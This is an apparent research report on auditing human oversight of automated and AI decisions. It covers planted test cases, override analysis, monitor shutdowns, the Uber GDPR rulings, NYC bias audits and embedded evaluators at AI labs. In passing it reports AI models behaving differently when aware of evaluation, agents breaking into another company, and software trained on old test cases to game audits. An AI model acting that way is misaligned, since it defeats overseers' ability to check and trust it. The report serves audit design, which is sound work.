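Experts estimated that about 12 of those 970 were wrong. If caseworkers choose at random, the 20 extra overrides will on average correct 0.25 errors (20 × 12 ÷ 970) and introduce 19.75. Before the target, review increased the number of correct decisions by 6 in 1,000. With the extra overrides, review would reduce that number by about 13 or 14 in 1,000, so the office would do better without it.

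Caseworkers who choose their extra overrides carefully will do less damage. But to avoid making things worse, at least 10 of the 20 extra overrides would have to correct one of the 12 errors they had previously missed.

The office could measure the target's effect by applying it only to applications with odd reference numbers and telling caseworkers so. If caseworkers overrode 5 per cent of recommendations on odd-numbered applications and 3 per cent on even-numbered ones, the target would probably account for the extra 2 points. Experts could then check whether overrides in the odd-numbered group were correct less often. The comparison would underestimate the effect if caseworkers changed their habits for both groups.

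Rewarding caseworkers for their scores on a mix of right and wrong planted recommendations would be safer, because one who overturns 5 per cent of cases at random will catch only about 5 per cent of the planted errors.

### What the remedies cost

Unannounced checks work only until people recognize the checker. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a hospital infection specialist described a nurse who saw the auditors arrive and went and warned colleagues, "they're out there observing. Wash your hands". At hospitals that used students as observers, staff did not know them for about the first month but then worked out what they were doing.

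In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, researchers gave observers a cover story and limited their visits to 15 minutes. Short visits reduce reactivity, but each one yields fewer observations, so the hospital needs more visits. When decisions are recorded in files, an auditor can easily avoid reactivity by sampling cases that staff decided before the audit was announced.

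*Continuous logging* leaves no unwatched period, but it costs more. Using EPA figures from 1993, Zou estimates that a particulate monitoring site costs about $21,000 a year for measurement every sixth day and $41,000 for daily measurement. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily measurement would add about $12 million a year to the national cost of $48 million. Measuring every third day might be enough in many places, since Zou found no significant gap on average at sites that follow that schedule.

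Continuous systems also break down, and people may resist them. Casaroto and colleagues had technical problems almost half the time while validating their system, including staff moving the camera. They also suspected that some staff disliked wearing electronic badges because they worried about being monitored.

Whoever controls a continuous monitor can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether American air monitors tended to shut down when local governments had forecast bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor should therefore check whether gaps in a log coincide with times when a bad result was likely.

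A check can also be hard to predict even when everyone knows it will happen. *Fluorescent Marker Monitoring and Nurse-Led Feedback for Operating Room Environmental Cleaning* describes checks in which a hospital marks surfaces with a substance visible only under ultraviolet light, then looks for marks that remain after cleaning. Cleaners who do not know where the marks are have to clean everything to be sure of passing. But the marks show only whether someone wiped a surface, and cleaners may learn where they are if the hospital always uses the same places.

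Random monitoring dates would make it harder to reduce air pollution only on monitored days, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would cost more to administer. Random dates would do little good if the local agency that operates the monitor learned them in advance.

A second, independent instrument can cost little compared with the problem it reveals. In conference slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the funding for the diesel road tests at about $69,387. The second instrument must not share the first one's weakness, so repeating the same test in another laboratory would not have been enough.

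Two instruments may also give different results for reasons other than reactivity. In the Brazilian hospital, the human observers and the electronic system differed by about 6 points even when they covered the same periods. It helps to measure the usual difference first, by running both instruments for a while when nobody has a reason to behave differently, and to treat only a larger difference as a sign of reactivity.

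The benefits office could have experts re-examine randomly chosen files and compare the results with its access log. If announcing an audit leads caseworkers to open more files but the experts find as many errors as before, caseworkers may be opening files without reading them, or reading them and missing the errors. Planting test cases with an obvious mistake on the second page would help distinguish between the two explanations.

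## What have checks of AI oversight found so far?

In Europe, the legality of a decision can depend on whether human review of it is real or just a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The rule doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much that person must do.

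### What counts as human review

European regulators' guidelines, last revised in 2018, set a test for human involvement in decisions. Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the involvement must be more than symbolic and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

An auditor can often tell from documents alone whether overseers have the authority to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

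The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard is stricter than the GDPR test, which reviewers could pass while still missing most of the software's errors, but the EDPS does not offer it as a legal interpretation. The EDPS also recommends that organizations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

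Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Act's first duties for these systems are now due to apply from December 2027, so nobody can measure compliance yet. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that Article 14's principles still need to be turned into practical steps.

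### Uber's fraud reviewers

Two courts in Amsterdam applied the GDPR test to Uber's reviewers and reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure. Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud by drivers. Four drivers whose accounts it had closed claimed that the software had made the decision. Uber replied that a specialist team investigated the software's warnings under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

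In 2021, the district court ruled on the basis of Uber's explanation that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. The court had a description of the formal policy, but this did not show what the two employees did in these cases.

In April 2023, the appeal court ruled in favour of three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court was not persuaded that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

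The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court thought made human involvement plausible. An interview suggests that someone looked for information the software lacked, but it does not prove that the driver's answers could have changed the result.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. This summary needs some caution because it conflicts with the others on the outcome of the case, but such evidence would have helped. Uber could have shown how often its team investigated a warning and cleared the driver.

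The appeal court found too little evidence of human intervention. This finding concerns what Uber could show; the team in Kraków might have studied each case carefully but kept poor records. An Uber spokesperson said that the court had failed to recognize the company's robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers from 2018 to 2020.

On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions. The case was about disclosure and provides little evidence of how well anyone reviewed the decisions.

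The rulings also made it harder for people to find out whether a review was real. Metikoš points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. A driver may therefore need to show that the review was symbolic before getting the information that would reveal whether it was. The Austrian regulator had read the same provision more broadly in 2020 and ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated.

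Winning the right to information did not guarantee receiving it either. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April decision. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority went further than the appeal court and fined Uber €824,990,000. Its investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, and the French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some decisions, namely temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

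This finding is that the practice was missing, whereas the appeal court had found only that Uber had not shown that it existed. The two findings also cover partly different decisions, since the 2023 case was about permanent deactivation for fraud.

Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it has never automated permanent deactivations. Its main reply on temporary suspensions for suspected fraud is that they were usually brief. That would make them less serious, but it would not mean that a person had reviewed them. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, so its size does not indicate how many drivers were affected. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, so the decision does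 not show how Uber reviews drivers now.

### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, publish the results, and post a notice with the job listing. The law does not require tests of human review, but it is useful here because outsiders can look for the published results and notices.

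The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. According to AI Audits USA, a ratio below 0.80 is a conventional sign of possible discrimination. The ratio measures only the software's selections, so even a good result doesn't show whether recruiters catch its mistakes.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The more than 95 per cent without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, because it leaves employers considerable freedom to decide whether their tools fall within it. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tools, because it decided that the law does not cover its tools, or because it ignored the law.

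Calculating compliance requires knowing how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. These hypothetical figures show how widely the posting rate varies with that number.

| Employers using a covered tool | Share that posted an audit |
|---:|---:|
| 18 | 100% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 9% |
| 391 | 5% |

The true rate is probably well below 100 per cent, but the students' count is not enough to determine it. That would require inside access to a sample of the silent employers to find out what software they use.

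The study's evidence about notices is somewhat stronger. Eighteen employers had posted audits and only 13 had posted notices, so at least five had posted an audit without a notice that the students could find. An employer that publishes an audit has probably accepted that the law covers its tool, so a missing notice is harder to explain than if the employer had posted neither. But the students could have overlooked a notice, and an employer unsure about the law might have published an audit as a precaution.

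Consumer Reports took part in the research, and its *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* concludes that job seekers, the intended readers, cannot be expected to find or use even the documents that exist.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city agency that enforces the law. Among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

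This works like the back-checks in Gujarat. If all 17 cases were real and included the one the agency found, the agency had caught about 6 per cent of them. But these are cases of "potential" non-compliance, which still has to be confirmed. The 32 companies also may not be typical of New York employers, so 17 out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the citywide rate.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Because applicants were often unaware that software had screened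 them, a low number of complaints, like a low number of appeals, would be weak evidence of compliance.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. If the agency now searches more actively for violations, it may record more of them even while employers' conduct improves. Fariss argued that this had happened with reports of torture.

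A state audit drew attention to one city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies were using more tools or leaving fewer out of the report. Comparing the list with purchasing records for a few agencies would help show which.

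### Professionals overseeing biased software

Publishing a bias audit would matter less if human reviewers reliably corrected the bias. The Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether reviewers do this.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock, which stood in for doing a job. They also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of software. The "generic" software used applicants' gender and nationality among other facts, while the "fair" software left both out.

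The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 477 of them to see the generic software's grades, 474 to see the fair software's, and 460 to decide alone. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and told those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

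The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic software. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

The recommendations still influenced the professionals' decisions. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair software, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic software, which strongly favoured men and to a lesser extent Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

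As with the judges in Virginia, the software influenced the professionals even though they often overrode it. They also acted on their own preferences, so the fair software did not produce fair decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic software. The experiment supports this, but the professionals may still have reduced the discrimination considerably compared with software deciding alone. They followed the software so loosely that its own choices would probably have favoured men much more heavily than theirs did. Professionals deciding without the software were biased against men, and using it turned this into a bias against women.

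The experiment used an invented task with small payments, so it cannot show how often banks or employers discriminate. The professionals could not interview anyone or look for missing facts. They also had a financial reason to follow the software, since most would have earned more by always following it.

The 13 participants who were interviewed saw their role as representing their employer, and none expressed any willingness to challenge its guidelines. This suggests that staff in a real company might not challenge theirs either. The participants also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A company could provide both, then repeat the experiment with its own staff to see whether the advice and feedback helped.

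Other professionals have relied on AI too much. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. This result differs from that of the hiring experiment, which is a reason to test reviewers in their own job. People may trust software to read an image but doubt that it can judge an interview.

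### Scoring AI companies on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies also signed voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the companies had kept them.

The eight commitments were often vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original text. The three indicators for red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, were whether the company did it internally, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered the listed risks. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company got one point for each indicator if they found enough evidence for it.

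OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 per cent). The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. The average for that was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

The score's numerator counts published evidence rather than completed actions, so the score is not an implementation rate. Wang and colleagues note that a company may keep a commitment without saying so, and that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

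A company's silence is therefore much better evidence of a broken promise for some indicators than for others. Seven of the 30 concern public reporting, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. If a thorough search finds no report, the company has probably broken that promise, because a report nobody can find is not public in any useful sense. But a company could run an excellent program for detecting insider threats and not disclose it for security reasons. The 17 per cent average for model weights shows very poor disclosure, but it does not show that 11 companies left their models unprotected.

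A company could also keep an undeserved point if it published a good policy and then ignored it, because the researchers used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Excluding these sources treated companies consistently, but it let them control their own scores.

Some differences between companies may have little to do with effort. Apple signed in July 2024, about five months before the search ended, while the first seven companies had 17 months. Several others mostly did not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have done more to keep their promises, or they may have been more used to documenting their work.

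The scores also don't measure what the commitments achieved. A company that already invited outsiders to attack its models in 2022 would get a point for doing so in 2024, even if signing changed nothing. Scoring the same 30 indicators for the year before each company signed would help, although a higher score after signing could still reflect greater openness about old practices. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment within about six months, and say which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. An auditor with access to internal records could then check a sample of those claims.

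## Which methods can be used to audit AI oversight, and what does each need?

Each method of finding a gap between policy and practice depended on a feature of its original setting, such as an announced number of shares, smoke that a second person could measure, or a cutoff between two risk levels. Auditors of human oversight of AI have to check which of these conditions hold and arrange for any that are missing.

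### What each method needs

To compare what an organization promised with what it did, an auditor needs a specific promise, such as "a person will read every refusal before it goes out", rather than "appropriate human oversight". The comparison is easier for AI than in most fields because software can log every recommendation, opened file and approval. But the organization under audit usually keeps the log and decides what goes into it.

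Observation is harder. In Douglas County, teams discussed each referral aloud for about 12 minutes, which gave an observer plenty to record. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may silently approve dozens of changes in an hour. An observer would need screen recordings and would sometimes have to interrupt to ask what the reviewer had just checked.

Auditors can also have too much material to review themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers described the agents they used as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

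Test cases work well for short decisions with a clear answer. When an agent works on a problem for days, the right answer may be unknown. An auditor can still plant a fault with a known correction and see whether the reviewer finds it. For example, one file in a long financial analysis could leave out every refund. This measures how well reviewers catch that kind of fault, but not whether the whole analysis is right. If another AI system does the checking, it may also recognize the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour.

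Independent re-measurement worked in Gujarat partly because a second team could return to the same factory chimney ten days after the auditor's visit. A developer may update an AI system several times between an audit and a second check. If the developer saves each version with its settings and inputs, a second auditor can run the audited version again. The second auditor cannot rerun human review in the same way, but can ask other reviewers to decide the same cases.

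Override rates suit software that recommends yes or no. With an agent, people may instead edit its plan, stop it halfway or ask it to start again, so the auditor has to decide which of these count as overrides. Frequent updates create opportunities for natural experiments, but developers often change several things at once, as ICE did with its risk tool.

| Method | What made it work | Does AI oversight meet the condition? | What someone has to supply |
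|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing promise with execution | A countable promise and an independent record | Partly. Logs can be complete, but promises are often vague and the developer holds the logs | A definition of a review, and a copy of the log that the developer cannot edit |
| Inside observation | Visible work at a pace an observer could follow | Sometimes. Much review is fast, silent and on screen | Randomly chosen shifts, screen recordings and freedom to talk to staff |
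| Test cases | Realistic cases with known answers | Usually for short decisions, seldom for long tasks | Planted faults, and a way to intercept the results |
| Independent re-measurement | Something stable to measure, and a measurer with no customer to please | Seldom. Systems change, and companies choose their evaluators | Saved versions and inputs, and independent funding |
| Override analysis | Separate records of the recommendation and the decision, and a way to judge both | Often for yes-or-no recommendations, less often for agents | Expert decisions on a random sample that includes accepted recommendations |
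| Natural experiments | A change that affected some cases and not comparable others | Often, but several changes may arrive together | A dated list of changes, and updates that reach users in random order |

### Access to AI companies

Most entries in the last column depend on the developer's cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Both also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A legal duty would make access less dependent on goodwill, and Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

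Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, begins a six-week pilot in early December.

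Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had also promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The terms of access determine which methods an evaluator can use. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see a selection of internal evaluations, many transcripts of earlier tests, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will have some idea of how selective the evidence is. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions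 of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Limits on conversations could be a bigger problem for auditors of human oversight than for model testers. Testers can read transcripts of a model's behaviour, but only colleagues may know that a reviewer approves everything on Friday afternoons. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

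Interviews also require staff to feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, interviews inside the company will make practice look better than it is, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

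An earlier METR study shows what internal access can add to an audit. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff so that METR could find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

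METR could also compare the published report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. Nobody outside the company could have found this difference from the published report alone.

Readers have little chance to check METR's work, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, had no important redactions beyond those it noted. When an auditor has the right to disclose redactions,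 readers can learn that evidence is missing, but they still can't judge that evidence.

Companies also choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from firms it has not worked with before, while letting established evaluators control their conclusions. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter proposing that evaluators not accept payment that depends on their findings. That rule would remove the most direct incentive to be lenient, but evaluators who hope the company will invite them back would still have one. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random for this reason.

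### Proposals for measuring oversight

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to define or measure oversight. None of them is an established standard.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judges effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the weakest form it describes, people take over when the system fails. A more demanding form requires them to detect the system's errors. The most demanding is synergy, in which people correct wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally so that people and the system together outperform either alone.

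They also distinguish three layers of oversight. In the benefits office, a caseworker who corrects one application provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices that the software refuses too many renewals and retrains it provides systemic oversight. An official who makes the office follow the law provides compliance oversight. The distinction could keep an auditor from crediting caseworkers with improvements that came from retraining. But measuring a reduction in harm requires a counterfactual, so anyone using this definition still needs an experiment or a good substitute.

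Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is concerned with AI systems that check software written by similar AI systems. The two may share blind spots. Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure this:

ρ = checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws ÷ checker's miss rate on independently planted flaws

Suppose an AI agent's code has a flaw in 10 per cent of tasks, and the checker misses 20 per cent of planted flaws. If the checker missed the agent's own flaws at the same rate, 2 per cent of tasks would end with an undetected flaw (0.10 × 0.20). If it actually misses half of them, the figure is 5 per cent and ρ is 2.5. The extra 3 percentage points are the covariance between the two systems' failures, which measures their tendency to fail on the same tasks.

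The same ratio can apply to people. A caseworker who reads the software's reasons first may make the same mistake as the software, and would then catch planted errors more easily than real ones. The builder's own flaws are difficult to find. If the auditor knows only about flaws that somebody eventually noticed, the sample omits those that everyone missed, and ρ will probably be too low. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems in different roles fail together, and says this still needs a direct test.

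*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the agent and its reviewers as one system. An organization first runs the agent on representative cases. It then compares rules for sending cases to a person and looks for the cheapest one that meets a chosen reliability target. Finally, it tests that rule, unchanged, on cases not used to select it.

A test of this method used 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a target accuracy of 76 per cent, the first needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the second in 29.6 per cent. An agent's accuracy without review is therefore a poor guide to how much review it needs. The amount of review also depends on whether the organization can tell which answers are likely to be wrong, for example from the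 agent's stated confidence.

The results also depend on how good the reviewers are, and the method takes a model of human oversight as an input. Suppose an agent gets 72 of 100 cases right, and the rule sends 30 cases to a person, including 12 of the 28 errors. If the reviewer corrects all 12 and introduces none, 84 cases end up right. If the reviewer corrects only 60 per cent of the 12, about 79 cases end up right, which would miss a target of 80. An organization could measure the catch rate with cases seeded with known errors instead of assuming it.

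### An audit of 10,000 cases a month

Suppose the benefits office has grown and now reviews 10,000 recommendations a month. The software is still wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and caseworkers still override 3 per cent. The auditor plans to collect evidence for three months.

In a log audit, the auditor and the office first agree on what counts as a review. The auditor then uses the log for all 10,000 cases, so the implementation rate has no sampling error. For each case, the log records the recommendation, the software version, how long the file was open, the final decision and any reason for an override.

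Each month, experts working blind decide a random sample of 400 of the roughly 9,700 accepted cases and 70 of the 300 overrides. Suppose that after three months they have found 15 errors among 1,200 accepted cases, which implies about 360 among all 29,100. If 60 per cent of the 900 overrides corrected an error, caseworkers caught 540 of about 900 errors, a catch rate of 60 per cent. Because the estimate relies on only 15 errors found in accepted cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 73 per cent.

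*Seeded cases.* Every month the auditor adds 100 fictional applications with wrong recommendations and 100 with right ones. This raises the share of wrong recommendations in the queue only from 3 to about 4 per cent. With 300 planted errors over three months, a catch rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Half of the planted errors copy the software's past mistakes, and experts invent the other half. If caseworkers miss 50 per cent of the copied errors and 30 per cent of the invented ones, Ghanem's ratio is 50/30, or about 1.7, and a test using only invented errors would have overstated the catch rate.

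*Randomization.* The office assigns cases to caseworkers at random. If each review takes half an hour, it needs about 33 caseworkers, each handling around 300 cases a month. A caseworker who overrides the AI in 3 per cent of cases in the long run has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of overriding none of 300 (0.97³⁰⁰), so with random assignment, a month without overrides is worth investigating.

Each month, the auditor selects 300 borderline claims on which two versions of the software disagree and experts consider either answer defensible. For each claim, the auditor shows the caseworker one version's recommendation, chosen at random. If caseworkers pay 70 per cent of claims when they see "pay" and 50 per cent when they see "refuse", the recommendation changes about 20 decisions in every 100.

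Observation requires someone to spend ten half-days a month at randomly chosen desks, which is enough to watch about 80 reviews. The observer compares the log with what caseworkers read, asks them what would have changed their minds, and traces formal objections.

The auditor writes down in advance which results would indicate nominal review. One column of the table shows a nominal office, where caseworkers override 3 per cent of recommendations at random. The other shows an example of review with some substance.

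| Measure | Review with substance | Nominal review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted errors that caseworkers overturn | 60% | 3% |
| Planted correct recommendations that they overturn | 1% | 3% |
| Overrides that correct an error | 60% | 3% |
| Borderline decisions that the recommendation changes | 20% | 94% |

The override rate is 3 per cent in both offices. The first two rows are the most useful, because reviewers who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will overturn both equally often. Three hundred planted cases of each kind are enough to tell a 10 per cent catch rate from a 3 per cent one. The last row is weaker evidence on its own, because a sensible caseworker may follow the software when either answer is defensible.

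Some offices will fit neither column. If caseworkers read files carefully but catch few errors, their review is genuine but ineffective. They may need better information or training, and telling them to spend longer on each file would probably not help much.

### Cost, privacy, harm and gaming

The plan takes a lot of staff time. Caseworkers spend 5,000 hours a month on reviews, and the fictional cases add 100. Experts spend 470 hours if each file takes them an hour, and the observer spends 40. The additions come to about 12 per cent of the review time, excluding the time needed to write the fictional cases. Experts account for more than three-quarters of the added time, so the office could run the full audit for three months a year and continue only the fictional cases and observation in the other nine. The average would fall to about 5 per cent. The time would be harder to reduce for an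 AI agent's long tasks, because an expert may need days to check one.

An audit also exposes private information. Experts read applicants' financial records, and the log tracks caseworkers minute by minute. The experts can work under the office's confidentiality rules and publish only totals. Caseworkers have reason to worry that managers will use the log to discipline people for working slowly, so the auditor could withhold individual results from managers and give them only team figures. That would make it harder to deal with a single careless reviewer, so the office could agree in advance to let the auditor name someone, but only after a second, larger test.

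Planted errors could do damage if they took effect, for instance by sending money to a fictional applicant. The office has to mark these cases in a system that caseworkers cannot see, and block any payment or letter they generate. Someone testing reviewers of AI-written code should plant faults in a copy that nobody can release. Real applicants will still wait slightly longer, because the fictional ones take up about 2 per cent of the caseworkers' time. The borderline claims raise a harder problem, since a random choice may affect whether a real person gets housing support. The office should tell applicants that it runs such tests and automatically review refused claims in this group a second time.

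Caseworkers may learn to recognize the fictional applications, and managers may warn them when to expect more. The auditor should therefore keep the answers secret, choose the timing at random and replace the cases regularly. A developer could also train its software on old test cases, which would make it perform better on them than on real applications. The office could also manipulate the results by moving difficult claims into a category that does not require review. To detect this, the auditor has to count all the office's decisions each month, including those that never reach a reviewer.
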